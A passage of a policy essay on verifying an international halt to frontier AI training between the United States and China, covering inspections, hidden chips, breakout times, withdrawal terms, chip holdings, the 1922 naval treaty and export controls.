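Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments protect military secrets first and economic power second. If so, both Washington and Beijing would guard military and intelligence work most closely, but their next priorities would probably differ. The United States has the more advanced companies, so it would have more to lose from the theft of weights and training methods, and a single copied file could wipe out its lead. China might worry less about weights, since developers such as DeepSeek publish theirs, and more about revealing how many good chips it has. If it turned out to have few, it would be in the same position as Britain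 in the 1930s.

China may also have more to fear from inspections than the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for a state that controls its press and whose government or military runs the sites, because inspectors there learn more that isn't already public. It is worse still where the sites help protect the regime from its own people, as Saddam's palaces did. Many American data centres belong to private firms and do mostly civilian work, which leaves less for inspectors to expose, but this advantage shrinks as those firms take on classified contracts.

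### Known sites as targets

Consolidation would put more of these secrets, and more of the chips themselves, in places that a rival knows about, so one disloyal employee or one missile could do more harm. The added danger is limited for the largest campuses, which would stay where they are and are already hard to hide. Inspectors would also see inside them, including which cables and cooling pipes the site depends on. Clusters that rely on concealment would lose more. An army's server room that no rival knew about would appear on the register, or its chips would move to a building that foreign inspectors visit.

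Dedicated sites could also make inspection safer. States tolerated inspections of nuclear plants partly because the plants stood apart from other military activity, so a visit revealed little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, so that later inspections expose less. Moving chips off military bases would help, but not if the new site mixed secret and commercial work in the same halls.

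Some supporters of consolidation would welcome the vulnerability, since a state that can destroy its rival's chips can stop a breakout. But that ability also makes attacking a compliant rival more tempting. If both countries were equally exposed, each could deter the other, although in a crisis each might also see an advantage in striking first.

### Less revealing checks

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips immediately if governments granted access. They would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. They would learn how many chips there were and something about the building, but would not see any code. However, a count does not show what the chips are doing. Power meters might give a clue, but Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to identify workloads this way if a well-resourced state were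 trying to disguise them. Counting is therefore enough only if the chips are switched off. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option from the interwar years, when the powers could have made tanks easier to control by banning all motor vehicles. The cost to the civilian economy would have been enormous, as it would be if every AI chip were switched off.

Other checks would reveal only the type of work. Scher and Thiergart favour limits on the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast links inside it and slow links to the outside, so it could run models for users but not take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see any code, and the equipment would require only minor changes to existing technology. The group could still train a model by itself, however. At the speeds assumed in the MIRI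 draft, 128 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 22 hours and 10^24 in about three months. Enforcing the draft's limits would therefore require smaller groups or a separate check on long jobs.

Harack and colleagues propose a more ambitious system that would work as follows:

1. While a data centre runs a job, it produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes exactly which data and code it used without revealing them.
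2. The operator later sends the data and code, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and secured together.
3. The neutral centre confirms that they match the commitment, tests whether the job obeyed the rules, and releases only the result.

The commitments could come from security features already in some leading AI chips or from new hardware in the data centre's network. Either way, the two governments would have to inspect the equipment and monitor it continuously for tampering. Inspectors would therefore still see the site, though they would not need to see the work done there.

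This would largely remove the trade-off, but it isn't ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Those five years would start only when governments committed to the work. Harack and colleagues also think suitable network hardware might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy, but they leave its cost and difficulty at full scale unresolved. Scher and Thiergart sound more cautious. They call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order", doubt that the security of existing chips would withstand a determined state, and say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. Scher worked on both reports, so their agreement is not fully independent.

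An international body could carry out inspections with full access and tell the parties only whether each was complying. This might be quicker, but a government might refuse because the CIA infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq, and a single successful spy could do far more damage in a building that holds model weights.

Each side can also rely on the intelligence it already gathers without anyone's permission. Harack and colleagues expect this intelligence to reveal the broad shape of a rival's chips and power supply and to expose some false declarations, but not to show reliably and continuously what the rival's data centres compute. It might therefore support a limit on building very large campuses, much as it supported the limits on battleships. But it could not enforce a ban on particular training runs, and it might miss smaller sites.

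### Whether armed forces could be exempt

Governments might accept inspections more readily if military sites had separate rules. The nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the explosives needed for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend the omission, arguing that Iran might have rejected a deal that included the bases because access to them could have helped the United States choose targets, and that imperfect monitoring could still be enough to deter cheating.

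The same exemption would be much more dangerous in an AI agreement. Iran could not make a bomb from explosives alone, so inspectors who watched its nuclear material could safely ignore the bases. A military data centre, however, already has the main physical ingredient of a forbidden model. With 10,000 exempt H100-equivalents, an army could perform about 3×10^26 FLOP in a year, some 300 times the draft's ceiling and about 100 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. A general exemption for military data centres would therefore defeat the purpose of the agreement.

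A narrower exemption could exempt the chips inside individual weapons from inspection. Harack and colleagues expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work, but one drone or missile carries too little computing power for a large training run. Armed forces could also keep a small number of uninspected chips in data centres. The cap would have to apply to the total across all sites, because several sites might train one model together. A cap of 100 H100-equivalents would make a forbidden training run slow, but it would probably be far too low to satisfy a major military power.

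Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed locations while monitoring continued. Inspectors might examine and seal the hardware before anyone loaded secret work onto it. Keeping the locations secret would protect the chips from attack, but the inspecting state would have to rely entirely on the seals and the monitoring. Until such a system works, an agreement strict enough to stop forbidden training would have to either let foreign inspectors into military data centres or keep those data centres very small.

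## Hidden chips, withdrawal and a sudden restart

Even if both governments opened every data centre to inspectors, each would still have its chips on its own soil. A government could expel the inspectors and openly start a forbidden training run the same day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for catching secret violations do not prevent open ones. They rely on outside pressure and, ultimately, force to deal with open ones.

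This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want today fails because one of them could not be held to it later. A president who fears superintelligence may sincerely intend to keep the halt but cannot bind a successor who fears it less. In the worked example of the race, a government that believed the lower risk estimate did better by racing than by keeping the halt, so it would want to leave an agreement that its more worried predecessor had good reason to sign. The rival can foresee this and may refuse to sign.

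A long halt makes the problem worse, and Scher and colleagues want one that could last for decades. In the higher-risk case, a state needed about a 44 per cent chance that its rival would halt too. If the rival has a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing each year, the chance that it is still taking part falls below 44 per cent after 16 years. For a 30-year halt, the yearly chance of withdrawal would have to stay below about 2.7 per cent. This calculation is too harsh because it ignores the benefit of the safe years before a rival withdraws, but it shows how a small yearly risk adds up.

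*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, a defence of the rival design by one of its writers, also treats a deal's collapse as a bigger and more underrated danger than a secret project.

### How fast a state could restart

A state could restart with chips that it had hidden or with declared chips that it took back. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. A country with a million H100s that hid 1 per cent of them would have 10,000, performing 10^19 operations a second between them. They would reach 10^24 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, and 10^26 in about 116 days. If the same country took back the whole million, it would work a hundred times faster:

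| Size of training run | 10,000 hidden chips | 1 million retaken chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10^26 FLOP | 116 days | 28 hours |
| 10^28 FLOP | 32 years | 116 days |

The table assumes that all the chips can work efficiently on one run, which would be harder with a million than with 10,000.

Breakout time depends on how much training compute it takes to make a dangerous model, which nobody knows. Many existing models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train and have caused no catastrophe, so a 28-hour run to that level on hidden chips would break the MIRI draft's rules without necessarily endangering anyone. If the danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, other states would have less than four months to stop a run on hidden chips and little more than a day to stop one on retaken chips. If it begins at 10^28, the hidden chips are almost useless, and the main threat is a state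 that takes back its declared chips.

Better algorithms would shorten all these times. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a result that takes 116 days now would take 39 days a year later. A single invention can have a larger effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which would reduce 116 days to 16. The draft bans such research to prevent this, but a state willing to hide chips might also hide researchers. However, AI chips usually last only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink if inspectors controlled the supply of new ones.

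Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would remove the threat in the right-hand column for as long as rebuilding took, perhaps a decade or more. But it would also make any hidden chips more valuable. A rival that still had a million chips could do in 28 hours what 10,000 hidden chips do in 116 days, so it could overtake a cheat it discovered in time. Without those chips, it would have to find the hidden ones and disable them. Keeping the chips therefore offers some protection against defeat, though using them would restart the race, with all its risk of losing control of AI.

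Scher and colleagues, who chose to keep the chips, are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would stop "rogue states". Their optimism is less reassuring about the United States and China, because those two countries would do most of the enforcing.

### How quickly others would need to notice

Under the draft, a state accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council that runs the agreement can then order a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. By using all the time allowed, a state could keep inspectors out for six days, even if the council decided immediately. Ten thousand hidden chips would reach 10^24 FLOP before the state had to acknowledge the complaint.

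The council might also fail to order the inspection, because the United States or China could veto a visit to its own site. The inspected state must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. But a veto would arouse suspicion, and both powers would keep using their own intelligence services.

Others could stop a short run only by finding the chips before it started, but a longer run would give them more time. Suppose they need 30 days to confirm a violation and act on it. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 hidden chips would take about 116 days, so they would have 86 days to notice it. To reach the 36 per cent chance of detection that deterred cheating in the worked example, they would need about a 15 per cent chance of discovering it each month. With 1,000 hidden chips, the run would take more than three years, and a chance of about 1 per cent a month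 would be enough. With 100,000, it would take less than 12 days and finish before anyone could act.

### How findable hidden sites are

Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. If they are right, the largest hidden stocks, which are the most dangerous, are also the easiest to find.

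*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also finds that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents when nobody is trying to hide them. But it concludes that if a state actively conceals its sites, others cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A stock in that range could perform 10^26 FLOP in 12 to 116 days. The paper considers hidden sites the problem that decides whether verification succeeds, because every other check applies only to chips inspectors already know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise expects inspections to help find undeclared clusters but to struggle with sites that are well hidden and run with strict secrecy.

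A company that hides chips from its own government has to contend with sales records, reporting laws and the police, but a government that hides chips controls those tools itself. Scher and colleagues expect satellite images to help foreign governments find large sites but to be of little use for clusters of about 100 chips. They rate whistleblowers as very useful even for a cluster of 16, because a secret project needs many people and some may be afraid of what they are building. The draft would offer informants and their families asylum and cancel any contract that required their silence. Cash rewards might attract more informants, but governments could see them as payment for treason.

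Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. That could work well for new chips, but there is no agreed count of the older ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The gap between those figures is 90 times the hidden stock of 10,000 chips in the example, so unless the records improve, American inspectors could not tell a complete Chinese declaration from one that omitted that many chips. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips.

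They also think governments probably have no large secret facilities yet but may build some as they realise what superintelligence could mean for them. If so, each year without an agreement makes a later one harder to verify. The draft's appendix would have states register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth. Most of the world's AI chips are in large sites, so this would cover the majority quickly, but states would have more time to hide the chips in smaller clusters.

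### Putting chips beyond their owner's reach

A state could make its promise more believable by giving up the ability to break it. Killswitches, shared licensing and foreign hosting would each do this, but the draft leaves out these stronger measures.

Killswitches are the most direct option, since each country could permanently shut down the other's chips. A rival with such a switch would have much less to fear from a million retaken chips, because it could disable them as soon as their owner expelled the inspectors. But the owner would give a foreign power the means to cripple its AI industry and every public service that relied on it. A hacker or a false alarm could also trigger the switch. A state planning a breakout might begin by shutting down its rival's chips, so in a crisis each side would have a reason to use its switch first.

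Shared licensing, enforced by locks built into new chips, would work more gradually. A state that withdrew would lose the use of its chips when its last approval expired, without anyone having to attack it.

How much this reassures the rival depends on how often the approvals expire. If they lasted 30 days, a state that left just after a renewal could perform about 2.6×10^27 FLOP with a million chips. Keeping the total below 10^26 would require roughly daily approvals, and keeping it below the draft's ceiling of 10^24 would require a renewal every 17 minutes. The owner would want long approvals, because with short ones a lost connection or a diplomatic quarrel could stop its chips within hours. It would also want a majority of governments to be able to renew them, so that no single enemy could block renewal. But then the rival would have to win over other governments before it could stop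 a breakout. The locks also would not cover existing chips, which would remain under their owner's control until they wore out.

Killswitches and licences are only as reliable as the hardware that implements them. Scher and colleagues say such devices could be available with "a little technological investment", but they also estimate that robust controls would take two to five years, which seems more realistic.

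Moving key data centres to third countries depends less on perfect locks, because the host could seize the chips if their owner left the agreement. It might also carry less risk of war, because nobody would have to bomb the owner's territory. But the owner would rely on a foreign government for services at home, and its rival could bribe or threaten that government. The owner's armed forces would be especially reluctant to use data centres abroad, because their work there could expose secrets. The chips would also stay at home until the new sites were built, which would take time.

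All three arrangements reassure the rival by giving someone else the power to hurt the owner. A government might accept that more readily if it gave up control in stages and the other side matched each one. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* favours letting compute keep growing while states cooperate, and taking measures in advance that would make compute easier to control if the deal collapsed. It calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine in which each side's ability to destroy the other deters both.

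### Leaving the agreement

The draft has no end date, but a party may leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it must help the others confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also either transfer its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to council-approved custody or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties.

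A rival could therefore expect a state to leave lawfully only without its chips, but a government deciding whether to sign would have to accept that leaving meant losing most of its country's AI industry. The draft would also deny chips to states that never joined, so a small country might lose little by signing. But no agreement exists until the United States and China accept one, so by signing they would give up a freedom they have now.

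They might also object to the custodian. In an earlier version of *Article XV* that MIRI published online, a central international agency would have overseen the surrender. The later draft gives this role to the council. If the United States left, it would have to disable its chips or send them somewhere China approved. The draft does not specify whether a departing council member keeps its vote during the year of notice. A member that kept its vote could block every proposed custodian.

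These terms would not stop a state that intended to break out, which would keep its chips and ignore the notice period. They would still be useful, because leaving with its chips would make the state's intentions fairly clear and give others a recognised reason to act.

North Korea is the hard case. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. After intelligence pointed to undeclared plutonium production, the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea later withdrew from the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions despite the withdrawal, but Scher and colleagues concede that this was not enough to stop the programme. Other governments knew what was happening but had no response that North Korea feared more than it wanted the bomb.

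A small country that left an AI agreement might be easier to stop, because it would depend on a few foreign suppliers and its chips would wear out within years. The United States and China could hold out much longer, and either could veto action by the Security Council. An AI agreement would also have less room for failure than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down despite North Korea's exit and the refusal of India, Pakistan and Israel to join. Scher and colleagues think even one breakout from an AI agreement would be too many, because a single superintelligence could threaten everyone.

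### Force and the fear of war

The draft therefore allows "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, that is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, states must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. An attacker must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules.

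Treaties usually leave such threats unspoken, and Scher and colleagues accept that this one could too. They spell the threats out because they think a clear threat deters better and written limits make abuse less likely. As precedents, they cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, reportedly carried out by the United States and Israel; the bombing of Iraq in 1998; and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. A nuclear power might well retaliate against an attack on its data centres, despite any promise not to. The threat of such an attack is hard to believe because carrying it out could start a nuclear war.

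The draft also lets each member judge the evidence for itself. The council reviews an attack only afterwards, and the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The intelligence might be wrong, as it was before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. A short breakout time makes such a mistake more likely. If a rival expelled inspectors from a million chips and the danger began at 10^26 FLOP, leaders would have about 28 hours to decide whether to attack. They would have to prepare the strike in advance, and the other side might see those preparations as a reason to attack first. Destroyed chips or working locks would give everyone more time to think, but these are the measures an owner is most likely to refuse.

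Leaders who suspected a secret project but didn't dare attack could also restart their own, so suspicion could end the halt even if nobody had cheated. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments might weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

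## Unequal holdings and the terms each side could accept

The United States has several times as many AI chips as China, so it would give up more under most agreements and could restart faster if one collapsed. The MIRI draft sets the same training limits for everyone but, apart from letting the council cap new production, does not set how many chips each state may own. A government that fears a breakout would want to negotiate chip holdings too.

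### Who has the chips

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips and money behind AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs data, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for the rest of the world.

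The gap is wider when compute is counted by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent, and the full American share is higher because other American firms own chips too. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of 17.1 million.

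One count measures where chips are located, and the other measures who owns them. American companies often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent chips there. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership figures although they train some of the most capable models. Inspectors would care mostly about location because they visit sites, while shareholders and finance ministries would care more about ownership.

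The ownership figures also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Together with the chips that Chinese companies own legally, it would give China about 8 per cent of the world's stock, or about 6 to 13 per cent across the range. The estimate is based on indictments and press investigations. Its main weakness is that nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed, so Epoch AI allows for a detection rate between 10 and 80 per cent.

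A country's share of AI compute depends on the unit used to measure it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures the holdings in Epoch AI's ownership data in gigawatts of power and puts China's share at around 11 per cent, about twice its share of computing capacity, probably because China's chips do less work per watt. A Chinese negotiator could therefore ask to count chips in H100-equivalents to get a smaller cut, or to count power to get a larger quota based on existing holdings.

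### What different formulas would cost

Suppose the United States has 75 per cent of the world's compute, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. The US and Chinese figures roughly match the shares of global AI cluster performance that Epoch AI found in each country in May 2025.

If both countries cut their stocks by 80 per cent, the United States keeps 15 points and China 3, so the United States still has five times as much as China. If they agree instead on a common ceiling of 3 points, they end up equal, but the United States gives up 72 points and China only 12. If they accept monitoring without cuts, inspectors see five times as much American compute as Chinese.

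Current figures make each formula more lopsided:

| Basis of the count | US and China now | After an 80% cut | Given up under a ceiling of 3 | US compute exposed for each unit of China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 75 and 15 | 15 and 3 | 72 and 12 | 5 |
| Location | 72 and 10 | 14.4 and 2 | 69 and 7 | 7 |
| Owner | 71 and 5 | 14.2 and 1 | 68 and 2 | 14 |
| Owner, with smuggled chips | 71 and 8 | 14.2 and 1.6 | 68 and 5 | 9 |

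The two ownership rows count only the five largest American companies, so they understate the American side.

An equal percentage cut would favour Washington by lengthening its head start if the agreement collapsed. If the world stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, the split by location gives the United States 14.4 million and China 2 million. On the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip speed, and if every chip could work on a single run, the United States would need about 8 days to reach 10^28 FLOP and China about 58. After an 80 per cent cut, they would need about 40 and 290 days. Both governments would have more time to notice a breakout and respond to it, but if the agreement collapsed and both raced, the American head start would be about 250 days instead of 50. Beijing could reasonably object to an equal cut for that reason alone.

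A common ceiling removes the United States' head start and so favours Beijing, at least on paper. It also makes cheating more rewarding. A ceiling of 3 per cent of the world's current stock would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than the central estimate of what smugglers have brought into China. If Beijing declared 600,000 and hid the smuggled chips, it would have about twice as much compute as the United States would have at the ceiling. The same hidden stock equals less than 5 per cent of what the United States has now. Washington would therefore need much better inspections for a ceiling than for monitoring alone. It would also have to consider that, if no other country held more than 3 per cent, the rest of the world could keep its 18 per cent while the two leaders had 6 per cent between them.

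Under monitoring without cuts, Washington would give up the most secrecy, but American companies could keep their chips and go on selling AI services. Beijing would learn more than it revealed, but it would have to open everything it had to monitoring and would be no closer to leading in capability. This is probably the easiest formula for both governments to accept, since they wouldn't have to agree on what a fair share would be, but it would leave both with the chips for a fast breakout.

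Any fixed limit on computing capacity in a treaty would soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that newly sold computing capacity doubles every nine months. Within a few years, a limit equal to a country's holdings when it signed would be a small fraction of what its companies had expected to own.

### A lead against a fixed second place

The United States would be giving up an advantage that may still be growing. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028, that could fall to around 1 per cent if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11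 per cent of Nvidia's output. An American president who believed these estimates would see little reason to hurry into a deal, unless he also feared superintelligence.

The same forecast should make an early freeze attractive to Beijing, because a treaty that fixed China's share at 10 per cent would leave it with a larger share than it would otherwise have. But Chinese leaders may not believe the forecast, and some outside analysts don't. Europe 2031, drawing on work by the AI Futures Project, assumes that China's share will rise to around 15 per cent by 2031. A government that expected such a rise would see a freeze as a way to stop it from catching up.

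An agreement is therefore hardest to reach when each government expects to pull ahead, and easiest when each expects the other to. If both expect to pull ahead, at least one is wrong, but it could take years for them to find out which.

Status would matter as well as numbers. When the United States tightened its chip controls in November 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry accused it of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China can denounce an export rule as American policy, but a treaty ratio of seven to one would require a Chinese leader to sign the inequality and defend it at home.

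### The naval ratios of 1922

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a lower limit than the other two largest navies on the tonnage of its battleships and battlecruisers, which were then the main measure of sea power. The United States and the British Empire could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000 (a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3), and France and Italy 175,000 each. The powers also agreed to scrap many ships and, with some exceptions, to build no new ones for ten years. The treaty bound them until at least the end of 1936, after which any party could leave if it had given two years' notice.

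The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American ships, more than he asked of any other country. The leading power thus gave up the most ships, but it might never have finished many of them, because they were still under construction and Congress was reluctant to pay for them.

Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, led its delegation and thought that Japan could not afford a building race against a much richer country. The navy already took about a third of the national budget. Without a treaty, Japan would probably have fallen below 60 per cent. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegates, so Hughes knew that Tokyo had given them permission to accept 60 per cent.

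In return for Japan accepting a smaller navy, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. An American fleet sent against Japan would have to fight thousands of miles from a major base, so Japan could be reasonably secure near home with a navy 60 per cent as large.

Many Japanese officers never accepted it. They considered 70 per cent the minimum for defence and saw the lower figure as a national humiliation. In 1930, a treaty signed in London extended limits to cruisers and other ships, which caused a political crisis in Tokyo. Over the next few years, opponents of the treaties forced their supporters out of senior naval posts. Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 also made a conflict with the United States more likely. In 1934, Japan demanded a common upper limit for the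 largest navies, which is equivalent to the ceiling formula. The United States and Britain refused. Japan gave notice of withdrawal that December, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

The treaty shows that a weaker power may accept a fixed second place if it expects to do worse without an agreement and if another term makes the inequality less dangerous. China might meet the first condition if Epoch AI's forecast is right. The second is much harder to meet with chips, because a fleet gets weaker as it sails away from its bases, while a model trained in Texas can threaten Beijing as easily as one trained next door. China's share would also be far smaller than Japan's. With ten points against 72, China would hold about 14 per cent as much as the United States, less than a quarter of the ratio that Japanese officers thought an insult. The nearest equivalent to the promise about Pacific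 bases would be a limit on what the United States may do with its larger stock, such as the MIRI draft's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. The ban would protect China only as long as it held.

### What the chip controls could buy

Washington could also offer to relax its export controls. It began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it reversed that decision in July. In December 2025, after meeting Xi, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the conditions set in January 2026 limited shipments to China to half of what American customers bought and required an independent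 laboratory in the United States to test the chips.

Few H200s have reached mainland China, and Beijing is partly responsible. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that a senior US commerce official told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal". By August, China was admitting the chips case by case, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Washington had approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The small deliveries are therefore a poor measure of how much Chinese companies want the chips, because Beijing was restricting imports to protect demand for Chinese ones.

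By November, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so this stock would add roughly a third to China's compute. The reported figure may be too high, though. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the chip family that includes the H200. At about $30,000 a chip, that is only about 80,000 chips. Nvidia then stopped shipping these products to China and did not publicly explain why.

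On 16 November 2026, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' renting of American chips in foreign data centres, which earlier rules had mostly allowed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the new terms. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100s. Data centres that already do so must get a licence within 90 days. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one, because Washington thinks smugglers use those countries. The rule could hurt China. Before it appeared, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according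 to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

This gives Washington something Beijing wants. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Bloomberg that export controls upset China more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. The two governments have already traded over them, through a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing to the United States. A similar exchange could reward China for declaring its chips or admitting inspectors.

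The controls might also make an agreement easier to verify. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating compute in fewer countries means fewer governments must take part. The new rule requires exporters to keep records of who uses foreign data centres, and some must report the type and number of chips they ship each month. Inspectors could check a register against these records.

But the way Washington has used the controls makes them a poor basis for trust. It allowed the H200 in January, then shut off rented compute in November through an interim rule that needed no consent from Congress or Beijing. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from an "important consensus" between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Commerce Department said the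 rule was meant to stop companies getting round existing restrictions, according to the Associated Press in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Even if both descriptions are true, a Chinese official could conclude that any limit on compute would become another tool for keeping China behind, and that Washington would reinterpret its promises whenever it found a gap.

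The controls also become less useful in bargaining the longer they last. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong thinks China's priority is to end its dependence on American technology within two to three years. Epoch AI's forecasts make that look very ambitious, but Beijing doesn't have to succeed to weaken Washington's bargaining position. Beijing has already turned away chips that Chinese companies wanted.

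Giving China chips in exchange for an agreement to limit chips would also leave the United States with a stronger rival if the agreement then failed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Washington could reduce the danger by sending chips only to monitored facilities, in small batches, and stopping shipments if China expelled the inspectors. It could also promise not to punish anyone for declaring smuggled chips. Washington would give up little by offering this amnesty, since the chips are already in China, and without it, owners who declared smuggled chips would incriminate themselves.

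### Monitoring mainly the United States

Negotiators could also set different terms for each side. Inspectors would monitor mainly American data centres, where most of the compute is, and China would receive benefits in return for accepting the American lead. These might include access to American AI services, a share of the profits, or looser chip controls.

China would gain evidence that the United States was not secretly building superintelligence, without having to open its own military and government sites. The United States would keep its lead and would not have to negotiate the inspections that are hardest to agree on. Scher and Thiergart note that if export controls and strong security preserved that lead, the US government could control frontier development through domestic regulation, at least for a while. Foreign monitoring would then let China check that the United States was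 enforcing its own rules.

The weakness of one-sided monitoring is that China's chips would go unmonitored. Two million H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 14 hours and 10^28 in 58 days. If superintelligence needed 10^30, they would take about 16 years, so light monitoring of China might be enough for some time. Better algorithms would shorten that period, as would any chips China received as part of its reward. The US administration would also have to persuade Congress to admit Chinese inspectors and pay China while getting little access in return. One-sided monitoring might therefore suit an early agreement to slow American development, but enforcing a halt on both countries would require inspecting China's chips too.

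## Political support in the United States and China

Even monitoring aimed mainly at American data centres would need the president to propose it and Congress to fund it. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments talked about AI more than they had in years, and some American politicians began calling for a pause. But the two governments have not agreed on how many chips either may own or what it may train with them, and the politicians who want a pause are not in the president's party.

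### What the two governments have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI. The last round had taken place two years earlier, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

The plan took shape during Xi's visit to Washington in September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. The two countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

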